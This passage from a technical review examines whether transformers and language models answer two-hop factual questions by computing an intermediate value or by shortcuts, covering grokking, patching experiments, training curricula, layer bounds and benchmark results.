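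Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested artificial graphs with small to mid-sized networks, and they consider it far from obvious that their result would hold for facts in natural language. They also tried a harder graph in which each path keeps branching. Transformers again did better than chance, but they had much more trouble when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths.

### A grokking curve without a readable value

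Neither of these shortcuts depends on grokking. He and colleagues found a case in which the learning curve looked like grokking on two-hop facts, but they couldn't find the intermediate value with the logit lens. They trained looped transformers on a world the same size as Wang and colleagues', with 18 two-hop training questions per in-distribution fact. The test questions joined two out-of-distribution facts.

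With the usual training data, the network fit its training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the logit lens began to show the right intermediate value in the network's middle layers on the test questions. The network's answers to those questions took much longer to improve and became stable only after a million steps.

He and colleagues then added training questions in two ways. Suppose "Imagine, performer, spouse" is a test question and both of its facts are out-of-distribution.

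| Added training questions | Example | What happened on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each out-of-distribution fact in the hop where the test uses it | "Imagine, performer, mother" and "Sean Lennon, father, spouse" | Within 300,000 steps, the logit lens found the intermediate value in every question answered correctly |
| Out-of-distribution facts in the second hop only | "Sean Lennon, father, spouse" | Accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the correct answers did not come with a recovered intermediate value |

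He and colleagues call the second result fake grokking, which assumes that the network doesn't compute the intermediate value. The logit lens can't establish that, because it misses values in a code the output layer doesn't read. The network could plausibly have used such a code here. The added questions taught it to use "Lennon, spouse" as a second hop, so it only had to align its state after "Imagine, performer" with its other states for Lennon, as the networks of Ye and colleagues eventually did. Those networks also seemed able to use intermediate values that they couldn't output.

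In a second experiment, which didn't rely on the logit lens, He and colleagues fine-tuned the trained networks on 2,000 new single facts, 8,000 old ones, and every two-hop question that joins two of those old facts. They then tested the networks on two-hop questions that involved the new facts. Networks with a readable intermediate value could use a new fact in the first hop almost at once. For example, after learning that Lennon performed another song, they could name the spouse of that song's performer. When the new fact was in the second hop, they usually found the intermediate value but not the answer. The network without a readable intermediate value learned the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones in either hop.

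That is a real difference in what the networks can do, and the learning curve is a poor guide to it. But the difference doesn't show that the failing network used a shortcut. A new single fact teaches a network to output Lennon's name. If the network uses a private code, representing Lennon differently when he is an intermediate value, learning to output his name may not produce the state its second hop requires, and the network could fail in the same way. He and colleagues also say they couldn't search widely for training mixes with this effect, because the runs take so long.

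He and colleagues also found that a network can follow the same path before and after grokking. On in-distribution questions, the logit lens showed the intermediate value in the middle layers in both cases. Networks trained quickly on the first set of added questions also handled new facts as well as networks that had grokked slowly. They conclude that the path for two-hop questions forms early, and that grokking gradually connects more of the stored facts to it.

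The results with new facts are better evidence for this than the logit lens results. Wang and colleagues had already found that intermediate values were readable long before the answer depended on them, so two networks can look the same under the logit lens but use the value differently. The finding may also apply only to networks that reuse their layers. An ordinary transformer has to learn second-hop facts again in its upper layers, so its grokking may involve learning how to get from the intermediate value to the answer.

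### Does closeness count as an intermediate value?

The summing model arguably represents Lennon in its own way, because its row for "Imagine" is a half-strength copy of the row for his name, and its answer depends on that copy. The copy can also be wrong, as a representation can. If the training data had said that David Bowie performed "Imagine", the song's row would have resembled Bowie's, and the model would have answered "Iman".

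But the model combined the two facts during training, when the song's row came to encode Lennon's link to Ono. It answers the question without first finding the performer, and it gives the same answer if the question never mentions one. In the terms used so far, this is a shortcut, although an unusual one that depends on the model having learned both single facts.

A transformer's embeddings can't show whether it computes the intermediate value. Its embedding for "Imagine" might lie close to Lennon's because later layers compare it directly with the possible answers, or because they use it to look up Lennon's spouse. These explanations are hard to separate in the simplest artificial worlds, where every performer has one song and one spouse, because a state that stands for "Imagine" identifies exactly the same things as a state that stands for Lennon. Separating them requires a world with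 several songs per performer and several first relations per song.

In such a world, patching could separate the two by changing the network's state for the performer but not the song. In "Imagine, performer, spouse", the researcher leaves the states at "Imagine" alone and replaces the middle-layer state at "performer" with one for Stevie Wonder. The new state should come from a question that doesn't involve a song, such as "Aisha Morris, father", since Wonder is her father. If the network looks up the spouse of whoever the state stands for, it should now name one of Wonder's spouses. If it compares the song with the possible answers, it should still answer "Yoko Ono", because the song hasn't changed.

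The converse test keeps the original state for Lennon at "performer" and replaces the states at "Imagine" with those for "Superstition", from the same layer onwards. A network that uses the song only to find the performer should still answer "Yoko Ono". Both tests should work for every second relation that applies to the two men, whether the second lookup relies on a table or on closeness between embeddings, because the answer would depend on the performer either way.

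*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* comes close to this test in its replication of Wang and colleagues' work. After grokking, its network usually still answered correctly when a state was replaced, or patched, with one for the same intermediate entity from a different single fact. Closeness between the original subject and the answer can't easily explain this result. Nobody has run a comparable test on Noroozizadeh and colleagues' path networks or on the network that He and colleagues describe as fake grokking. Patching would be especially useful for the latter because it can detect an intermediate value in a form that the logit lens can't read.

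## What makes training produce step-by-step computation rather than a shortcut?

In experiments so far, networks of nearly the same design answered two-hop questions in different ways, and some of the causes are clear. A high ratio of combinations to single facts favours step-by-step computation, looped transformers can reuse one copy of the facts, and identity examples can lead to a shortcut that works on new combinations. The outcome also depends on the number of steps, the number of layers, the size of the initial weights, and the order in which a problem lists its steps.

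### More steps need more data

Yao and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2-style networks on questions with two, three or four hops. In their larger world, the 500 entities form five tiers of 100, and each of the 20 relations links an entity to a random one in the next tier up. Every question starts in the bottom tier. All the networks trained on every individual fact. The table gives their accuracy on new questions by number of training questions. A dash means that Yao and colleagues didn't test that amount or that it exceeds the number of possible questions.

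| Hops | Possible questions | 20,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 99.9% | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 94.6% | – | – |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 100% |

Networks needed 10 times as many training questions to learn three hops as to learn two, and 100 times as many to learn four. In a smaller world with 250 entities and 10 relations, the factors were 5 and 20. Networks with up to 770 million parameters needed the same number of questions in that smaller world.

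Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but they tested only three question lengths and a few widely spaced amounts of training data, too few to establish that. They tried only 20,000 examples for two-hop questions, so those might need fewer. The number of examples needed also grows more slowly than the number of possible questions. The successful networks trained on half of the two-hop questions, a quarter of the three-hop ones and an eighth of the four-hop ones.

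The four-hop patching experiments, which change one hop's entity at a time, suggest that the successful network worked step by step. Changing the first intermediate value had its largest effect in layer 1 and little effect later. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changes at the third and fourth hops had their effects in higher layers. The researchers measured only how much the correct answer's probability fell, so they didn't check whether the network switched to the answer that the inserted entity implied.

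Longer questions involve more facts and allow many more combinations of relations. To find out which has more effect on the amount of training data needed, Yao and colleagues limited the choices for the first two relations in four-hop questions. With one choice for each, 20,000 training questions were enough, and the number needed rose quickly as they allowed more choices. They conclude that the number of relation combinations matters more than the number of facts.

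That conclusion is plausible, but the restriction also shortens the task. If the first two relations never change, each starting entity always leads to the same entity two steps later. The network could then learn the first three steps as one lookup and the last step as another. The patching experiments used only networks trained on unrestricted questions, so it is unclear how many lookups the networks trained on restricted questions performed.

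### Starting with easy questions

Training on shorter questions first greatly reduced the number of four-hop questions needed. Yao and colleagues trained a network on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and finally four-hop ones. The network needed 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 shorter ones, compared with 2 million four-hop questions without this curriculum. When they mixed all the lengths from the start, the network still needed 2 million four-hop questions. Mixing helped more in the smaller world, where it reduced the number from 80,000 to 40,000.

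The researchers also repeated the patching experiment during training. Without a curriculum, the effects of the first three intermediate values appeared together around step 17,000. With a curriculum, they appeared one after another, each in the stage that introduced questions of the corresponding length. A network that trains only on four-hop questions apparently has to learn several lookups at once.

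Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved a result of this kind for a related task. Their questions apply 2k permutations, or reorderings of N items, to a starting item x:

answer = σₖ(πₖ(…σ₁(π₁(x))…))

The prompt lists the σs, but the network must learn the πs and store them in its weights. The theorem applies to learners that receive only approximate averages over the training data, a common theoretical model of gradient descent. If such a learner trains only on full-length questions, the number of averages or examples it needs grows exponentially with k. This is because partly correct solutions give answers almost unrelated to the right ones, so the learner can't tell from the averages which partial solutions to build on.

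Adding examples with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k rounds removes the exponential requirement, and a transformer can then learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in k and N. The proof covers both training on the short examples first and training on all lengths mixed together. With mixed lengths, each layer gets no useful training signal until the layer below it has learned its part, so the layers still learn in order.

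Mixing works well in this proof but helped little in the larger world of Yao and colleagues, and the reason is unclear. One possible reason is that the proof makes training easier by fixing some of the weights at suitable values in advance and giving each question length its own output layer. However, Wang, Nichani and colleagues also trained a more standard transformer without these aids. It learned four-round questions from a mixture of 100,000 examples with one, two and four rounds, but failed when all the examples had four.

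### Do more steps need more layers?

If a network does one lookup after another, longer questions should need more layers. Yao and colleagues tested this in the smaller world, using amounts of data that were enough for a 12-layer network.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

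They call these experiments preliminary, and the shallow networks might have done better with more data or longer training. They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers, L, for questions with k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits used to store each number, d is the size of a hidden state, and H is the number of attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel) in each layer. The bound holds for only some sets of relations. For example, no lookups would be necessary if every relation mapped each entity to itself.

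The proof works by counting information. The relations come before the entity in the question, and tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the hidden states at the relations can't depend on the entity. Yao and colleagues also assume that the entity doesn't affect which tokens the network attends to. All information about the relations therefore reaches the last four tokens through 4HL vectors of pd bits each. Together these vectors must determine the composed function's output for every possible entity. Two suitably chosen relations can produce at least 1.5ᵏ different functions in k steps, so the vectors must carry more than k/2 bits. Therefore 4LpdH ≥ k/2, which gives the bound.

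If everything else stays fixed, the required number of layers therefore grows in proportion to k, but the constant of proportionality is very small. With this network's 12 heads and 768-number hidden states, and 16 bits per number, 8pdH is about 1.2 million. The bound doesn't require a second layer until a question has more than a million hops, so it can't explain why a four-hop network spreads its lookups over several layers.

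Wang, Nichani and colleagues, by contrast, constructed a transformer that solves k rounds of their task with only log₂k + 1 layers when k is a power of two. Each round applies a stored permutation and then one from the prompt. The first layer computes the result of each round for every possible starting point. The second layer combines neighbouring rounds into pairs, the third combines pairs into fours, and so on, so eight rounds take four layers and 1,024 rounds take 11.

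The two results don't conflict. In the construction, each position uses its result so far to decide where to attend next, which the lower bound's assumption about attention rules out. Each position can also attend to the entire prompt, including later tokens, and the hidden states get larger as k grows. The lower bound applies to the product of layers, heads, precision and hidden-state size, so a network whose hidden states grow with k could satisfy it with few layers.

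Yao and colleagues consider their assumption reasonable because they see no obvious way for entity-dependent attention to help with their task. The construction shows that such attention helps when the prompt lists half of the links. It is still unclear whether this attention could also help when the weights store all the facts.

The construction also shows that a network can compose functions correctly without computing every intermediate value. At the position that gives the answer to an eight-round question, the hidden state holds the results after one, two, four and eight rounds, but not after three, so a test for the third result there would find nothing. The four-hop network seems to have gone through its intermediate values in order, but failing to find an intermediate value on a longer question wouldn't show that a network used a shortcut.

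### Smaller initial weights

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and their typical size can affect which procedure the network learns. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences that contain a number followed by two operations to apply to it, along with other numbers that don't affect the answer. Each operation is written as a token: 1 means add 5, 2 means add 1, 3 means subtract 2, and 4 means subtract 8. For "36, 2, 4", the network should add 1 to 36 and then subtract 8, which gives 29.

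The training data gave correct answers for 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of operations. For the pair (3, 4), it gave x − 6 instead of the correct x − 10. The pair (4, 3) never appeared. A network that combines the two operations should answer x − 10 for (4, 3), while one that treats it as the mirror image of (3, 4) should copy the false rule and answer x − 6.

Networks with small initial weights tended to answer x − 10, and those with larger ones tended to answer x − 6. With still larger weights, deep networks failed even on new examples of the pairs they had trained on. In the two-layer networks the researchers examined most closely, the initial weights of a matrix with 400 inputs had a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the combining network and 0.05 in the copying one. For each initial weight size and depth, they reported the best result from nine learning rates, which may make the difference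 between small and large weights look clearer than it is. A GPT-2-style network showed the same trend.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the solutions. A network that starts with small weights has to enlarge them to fit the data, so it tends to find a simple solution first. It can fit all the training data by learning the four single operations and an exception for (3, 4). If it instead treats mirrored pairs as the same, it has to learn ten rules, four for pairs that repeat an operation and six for mixed pairs.

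The pair (4, 3) separates combining from copying, but it doesn't show that the network computes an intermediate value. Because all four operations are additions or subtractions, a network could combine −8 and −2 into −10 before applying either to x. The hidden states provide some evidence against this. In the combining network, the vectors at the first operation were similar whenever that operation gave the same result, such as 37 from 36 + 1 or 32 + 5. However, the first layer also copied x to the second operation, and the next layer merged information from both positions. The network therefore may not have applied the second operation to the result of the first.

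In a follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) left both (3, 4) and (4, 3) out of the training data, so there was no false rule. They varied weight decay as well as the size of the initial weights. Networks with large initial weights and little weight decay failed even on new examples of familiar pairs. With smaller initial weights and stronger decay, networks learned to handle familiar pairs, and going further in the same direction, they learned to handle new pairs too. Some networks that failed on new pairs gave the same wrong answer for (3, 4) and (4, 3), so they had learned that order doesn't matter but not what each operation does.

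The researchers then blocked the information from the second operation and compared the networks' outputs. Inputs with the same intermediate result gave similar outputs only in networks that could handle new pairs. This suggests that those networks compute the first step separately, although it doesn't show how the second step uses that result when nothing is blocked.

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained two-layer transformers to compose pairs drawn from eight random permutations of 16 items. The order of the permutations matters, so a network can't find the answer by adding two shifts. The networks were trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs and tested on the other 19. Without weight decay, test accuracy was about 15% for every initial weight size. With moderate initial weights and a suitable amount of decay, it was about 91%, but too much decay made the networks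 fail again.

Contrary to the earlier work, Ali found that moderate initial weights were more reliable than small ones. All 12 runs with moderate weights reached at least 84%, while only 8 of 12 runs with weights less than half that size got above 50%. Ali thinks this is because the composing solution develops more slowly from small weights and may not be finished after 20,000 steps. The two-layer networks in the 2024 study trained for roughly 92,000 steps, so both results could be right.

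The timing of weight decay also made a large difference. Applying it only during steps 5,000 to 10,000 gave 93% accuracy, while applying it only during the first 5,000 steps gave 15%. Starting the 5,000-step period at step 400 instead of step 0 raised accuracy to 93%. Ali argues that decay has no effect at the very beginning because the memorising and composing solutions have not yet diverged. But both periods include steps 400 to 5,000, so this doesn't explain why their accuracies differ so much. The result comes from three or four runs per setting, and the effect didn't appear in grokking on modular arithmetic.

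*Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller initial weights and stronger weight decay in language models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, scores rose from 21.8 to 40.2 for a model with 0.9 billion parameters and from 52.8 to 63.8 for one with 2.4 billion. Scores also rose on most other benchmarks, so the models may simply have improved in general. The researchers didn't test whether the models computed intermediate values.

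### The order of the steps

The way training data present a problem can also favour a shortcut. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network on problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c?" Each step after the first uses the result of the one before. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers wrap around after 22. The training problems had one to five steps, and they removed test problems that repeated a training problem's calculations beyond the first step.

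When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the network solved 100% of new problems with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones, although it had never trained on problems that long.

Patching gave good evidence of step-by-step computation. When the researchers changed the first number, the effects appeared mainly at the end of each step and moved to higher layers as the calculation went on. They then changed several numbers but kept the result of the second step the same, as in "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5" and "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10", which both give d = 15. Patching between such problems affected the answer during the first two steps, but the effect faded from the third step onwards. When d changed as well, the effect in those later steps was stronger. The later steps therefore seem to use the value of d rather than the numbers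 that produced it.

The researchers also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step takes up six tokens. The network failed completely when each token could attend only to itself and the five before it, but recovered quickly once attention could reach into the previous step.

They then trained a network on problems with the steps in varying orders. Its accuracy on five-step problems was only about 40%, even when the test problems listed the steps in the order of calculation. Its mistakes depended heavily on how many steps subtracted a variable from a number, as in "b = 3 − a". The table gives its accuracy on problems in calculation order, where guessing would score about 4%.

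| Steps that subtract a variable | 3-step problems | 4-step problems | 5-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | – | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | – | – | 3% |

This pattern suggests a shortcut. If no step subtracts a variable, the network can add up all the numbers with the signs in front of them. In the first example, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives 9, the correct value of c, without the network ever computing a or b. The order of the steps doesn't affect this sum. But if the second step is "b = 3 − a", the signs of the 6 and the 2 have to change, and adding the numbers as written gives the wrong answer.

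Lin, Xie and colleagues looked for the shortcut inside a larger, pretrained GPT-2 model by patching its states, after fine-tuning it on problems in varying orders. When the signs alone were enough to solve a problem, only the states at the numbers and at the end of the prompt affected the answer. When a step subtracted a variable, the state at that variable's name mattered too. The model may therefore combine the shortcut with some tracking of intermediate values.

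Few training examples contradicted the shortcut. Only a quarter of the steps after the first subtracted a variable, so about one five-step problem in 256 did so in all four later steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained in a fixed order had the same proportions in its data and lost little accuracy on such problems. But more data did help the pretrained model. Its accuracy on the hardest five-step problems in calculation order rose from 5% to 25% with twice as many problem templates, and to 47% with a further tenfold increase in five-step templates. Lin, Xie and colleagues stress that the weakness remained, but the improvement also suggests that the shortcut becomes less dominant when more training examples contradict it.

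They describe even the fixed-order procedure as relying on a pattern, because the network can always use the previous result without checking which variable a step names. But the procedure still depends on the intermediate values, so it isn't a shortcut in the sense used here.

The experiment doesn't show whether the network needs a fixed order or specifically the order of calculation. In that order, every value is available when the next step needs it. In reverse order, the network reads "c = 4 + b" before it has any information about b, and attention can't pass that information back to the earlier tokens, so the network has to leave most of the calculation until the end of the prompt. Training a network only on reversed problems would separate the two explanations, because the order would be fixed but each value would still come after the step that uses it.

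## Do language models answer two-step questions correctly when memory and guessing are ruled out?

The small networks in the preceding sections learned from data that researchers had built around two-hop questions. Language models learn mostly from ordinary web text, yet they answer some of these questions without writing out any reasoning. In October 2026, Detkov, Karish and colleagues measured how many in *ImplicitHop*. They switched reasoning off and asked about chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families got 37–64% of the two-hop questions right, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. The researchers counted a chain for a model only if the model had answered each of its single facts correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the errors.

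Ofir Press and colleagues named this problem the compositionality gap in 2022. As *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes it, a model shows the gap when it fails on two-hop questions although it gets the matching single facts right. As a number,

gap = wrong two-hop answers / two-hop questions for which the model knows both single facts

For the three model families above, the gap was 36–63%. The result was similar on *Omanic* (2026), another set of multi-hop questions, where models answering directly missed about 40% of the questions even when they knew every fact involved.

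### Longer chains and newer models

Another set of questions used real facts. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died (he was 86, so the answer is radon). Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right with two hops and 34% with three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the individual facts, and it got 96.8% of the full questions right when it could write out its reasoning.

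The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. The test supplied the start of each reply and counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning may have gone unreported, but hidden reasoning should have raised the model's score on four-hop questions above chance.

The best scores also depended on filler tokens, which are extra tokens with no bearing on the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after it. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 60% to 46% on two-hop questions and from 34% to 18% on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 dropped from 31% to 17% on two-hop questions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as the filler.

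Counting to 300 helps, which is odd because filler doesn't make the network deeper. The filler text is fixed in advance, so unlike a chain of thought, it can't carry the model's results back to the first layer. Filler does add several hundred positions where the model can compute. The model may use them to try the same lookup many times, but nobody has shown that it does.

Lookups that can run side by side are much easier for these models than lookups in sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 got 86% of sums such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was a similar sum, their scores fell to 7% and 36%. Both models can easily name an element from its number, so the difficulty must come from having to do it last. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' small transformers could compare two new people's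 ages but couldn't chain two new facts.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, can answer questions with more steps. One group of questions starts from a city and asks for the inventor its airport is named after, then for the number of letters in the inventor's surname, then for the element with that atomic number. Harder versions describe the city instead of naming it. Each row of the table adds one step to the row above. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.

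| Starting point in the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, whose farthest-downstream capital is Belgrade | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, whose longest river is the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at one question, so the gap between 70% and 62% may be noise. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any attempt. The questions were made up for this test, so the training data is unlikely to have contained the answers to the longer ones.

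Astra's design may explain part of this. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used looped layers for part of the model. Looped layers can look up a fact again after the model has found the intermediate value, which let small looped transformers answer questions that ordinary ones couldn't. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If the total depth has barely grown, access to the same facts at more than one stage could matter more than extra layers. But Astra and Sol presumably also differ in size and training, so these scores don't show how much the design contributed.

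### Right answers without two lookups

These scores alone don't show that the models looked up two facts, because training on web text can let a model reach an answer without looking up both.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate value is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and her name appears near "United States" many times in the text used to train a model. The model may answer correctly from that association without finding her birth year. Yang and colleagues call this a subject-object shortcut.

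The model may also answer "United States" because that is a common way to finish a phrase like "in the country of". This relation-object shortcut works without Johansson's name in the question. A third possibility is a partial match. "University of Washington" contains the name of a place in the United States, so a model can guess the country without knowing anything about the university.

Yang and colleagues counted 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset as open to such shortcuts. Newer tests guard against them to different degrees. Detkov and colleagues removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two of its entities that weren't neighbours in the chain, or if the name of an earlier entity contained the name of a later one. This filter misses links that exist only in text. For example, a web page about *Jaws* could mention 1946, the year Steven Spielberg was born, even if Wikidata doesn't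 directly link the film to that year. Some of the 37–64% may therefore reflect memory of such links.

The questions about ages and atomic numbers are harder to memorise, because people rarely have a reason to mention Tesla's age and radon together. Always giving the most likely answer would have scored under 5% on them. The older models' low scores also suggest that the questions are hard to guess, since GPT-4 answered only about a tenth of them correctly.

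### Questions with the usual shortcuts removed

Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a dataset of roughly 100,000 questions, to exclude all three shortcuts as far as possible. From Wikidata, they chose pairs of relations whose single facts are well known but whose combination rarely comes up in ordinary writing. They left out combinations such as the creator of a novel's main character, because that person is the novel's author, whose name often appears with the novel's title. They also dropped questions whose answer happens to match some simpler fact, as with Johansson and the United States.

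The next filter removed most of the remaining questions. Yang and colleagues searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and discarded any question for which x and the answer, under any of their names, appeared in the same document. They used public collections as a substitute because most companies don't publish their training data. They also checked for such pairs with Google Search, and the strong results on some question types held up.

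For each model tested, Yang and colleagues also excluded questions whose answers the model might guess without seeing x, and cases in which it wrote the intermediate value before answering. They then measured how often the model answered the two-hop question correctly when it had answered both single-fact questions correctly. This rate is 1 minus the compositionality gap, calculated on the remaining cases.

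Accuracy depended almost entirely on the kind of intermediate value. Across 41 models from nine families, the best ones got about 80% right when the intermediate value was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located. They got 5–6% right when it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. Models also formed a representation of the intermediate value more often on the kinds of question they answered well. That fits step-by-step computation, but a correlation across question types can't show that the answers depended on that representation.

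The final dataset is very uneven.

| Intermediate value | Questions |
|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 |
| Country | 166 |
| University | 58 |
| City | 33 |

A single average over all 7,232 questions would be uninformative because it depends heavily on the mix of questions. A model that knew every fact and scored 80% on countries and 6% on years would get about 8% on the two groups together, but it would score much higher on a dataset made up mostly of countries. The 80% figure also comes from at most 166 questions, 101 of which ask about anthems by way of a university, so it covers only a narrow kind of question.

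The reason countries are so much easier than birth years isn't settled. There are about as many countries as plausible birth years, so the number of candidates can't be the main reason. Text about a university contains many clues to its country, such as place names, people's names and the language of its courses. By the early layers, a model may represent the university largely as a Norwegian or a Brazilian one, leaving only the anthem to look up. A birth year is a more isolated fact. Text also very often mentions countries together with their capitals, leaders and anthems, which trains a model to use a country as the input to another lookup.

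Such practice mattered for small transformers, which could use a fact as a second hop only if it had served as one in training. It may matter for language models too, but questions that go through a year no longer stop them as they did in 2024. Gemini 3 Pro answered many questions that go through a number, including some that go through a year, such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium.

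Even a perfect filter on co-occurring names can't rule out every shortcut. It rules out memorised answers, because a model can't memorise a pairing it has never seen. But in Lin and colleagues' summing model, training linked the song to the right spouse although the two never appeared together. A language model could link a university to an anthem in the same way, through other things it has read about from the same country.

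### Facts that no web page contains

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing 693 pairs of linked facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts.

For 450 of the chains, the models trained on the single facts and the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Some training answers to this question gave only the city, and others included the reasoning. For the remaining 243 chains, the models trained only on the single facts and were then tested on the two-hop questions. Each training question appeared in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples.

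The models could answer two-step questions when they wrote out the reasoning. When they had to answer directly, all four were at chance, although they recalled the single facts well. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability the model gave to the correct city. On average, it was about the same as the probability for a city picked at random from the other answers. A model with even a weak or partial method for these questions would have given the correct city a higher probability.

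Balesni and colleagues then tried two ways to help Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. In the first, they trained only layers 0–12 on the first-hop facts, then only layers 12–24 on the second-hop facts, and then all the layers on the two-hop questions. They ran this sequence twice. This stored each spouse in earlier layers than each birth city, as two lookups in one pass require, but the model's direct answers stayed close to chance.

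The researchers had reason to doubt that storage order was the whole problem. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of all two-step chains would be in the right order by chance, so a model limited only by storage order should score about 50%.

In their second attempt, Balesni and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning that pushed the layer 10 hidden state at the end of the description, here "Russ's spouse", towards the intermediate value, Hay. One version trained the state to decode to "Hay" under the logit lens, and the other trained it to resemble a vector for Hay. Neither version got the model to answer the two-hop questions.

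One reason may be that producing a name and using it are separate skills. "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output "Hay", and "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to "Hay" in the prompt. The single facts don't require the model's state before it outputs "Hay" to resemble the one it forms when reading "Hay". A penalty based on the logit lens shapes the state for output, which the next lookup may not be able to use. Some small looped transformers failed for this reason. The version that aimed at a vector for Hay might have fixed this, but only if the vector matched what the layers above 10 take as input.

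The training data may explain the chance-level result even more simply. Every test question joined two facts that the model had never seen inside a two-hop question. Ordinary small transformers never learned to answer such questions, however long they trained. Balesni and colleagues also supplied very few examples, with only one two-hop question for every two single facts in the 450 chains. Wang and colleagues' networks had at least 3.6 questions per fact when they generalised. The earlier work therefore roughly predicts this result, which is stronger evidence about newly learned facts than about everything a language model knows.

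The models did much better when one of the two facts came from pretraining. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. No document in its training data links this invented Kevin to Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, so the model must have combined the new fact with an old one. Balesni and colleagues regard this as decisive evidence that language models can do two-hop reasoning without a chain of thought.

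In this example the new fact is the first hop and the old one is the second. Small transformers also learned that combination eventually, but failed on the reverse. Python, unlike Hay, has appeared in pretraining both as an answer and as the subject of further facts, which would give the model a representation that works in both roles.

The success doesn't show whether the model combined the two facts while answering or during fine-tuning. The model may find Python and then look up its creator as it answers, which is step-by-step computation. Fine-tuning could instead have made the model's representation of Kevin more like its representation of Python, including Python's link to van Rossum, much as the song in Lin and colleagues' summing model took on the performer's link to the spouse. Patching could test this by replacing the state for Python with one for another language, such as Perl,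 and checking whether the model then names Perl's creator, Larry Wall.

The models also succeeded when both facts were invented but appeared in the same fine-tuning document. This result is harder to interpret, because a document that says whom Russ married and where she was born puts "Russ" and "Showing" a few words apart, and a model can learn to associate them directly. Yang and colleagues would have excluded such a question. Related real facts probably appear together like this most of the time, since an article about "Imagine" is likely to mention both Lennon and Ono.

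### Facts in the prompt

Models also answer two-step questions about invented facts correctly when the facts are in the prompt instead of the weights. Detkov and colleagues gave the models each chain's facts under made-up names, mixed with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. All three model families got every two-hop question right and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. Accuracy fell quickly on longer chains. Kimi, the best model, went from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six, while DeepSeek and Nemotron did no better than guessing by five or six hops.

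These models score 100% when the facts are in the prompt and 37–64% when they rely on memory, which suggests that following two links isn't hard in itself. Attention makes facts in the prompt available to every layer, unlike facts in the weights, so a model that finds the first answer in layer 12 can still find the second in layer 15. Even with the facts in the prompt, scores fall on longer chains because the model has to resolve each link before it can follow the next.

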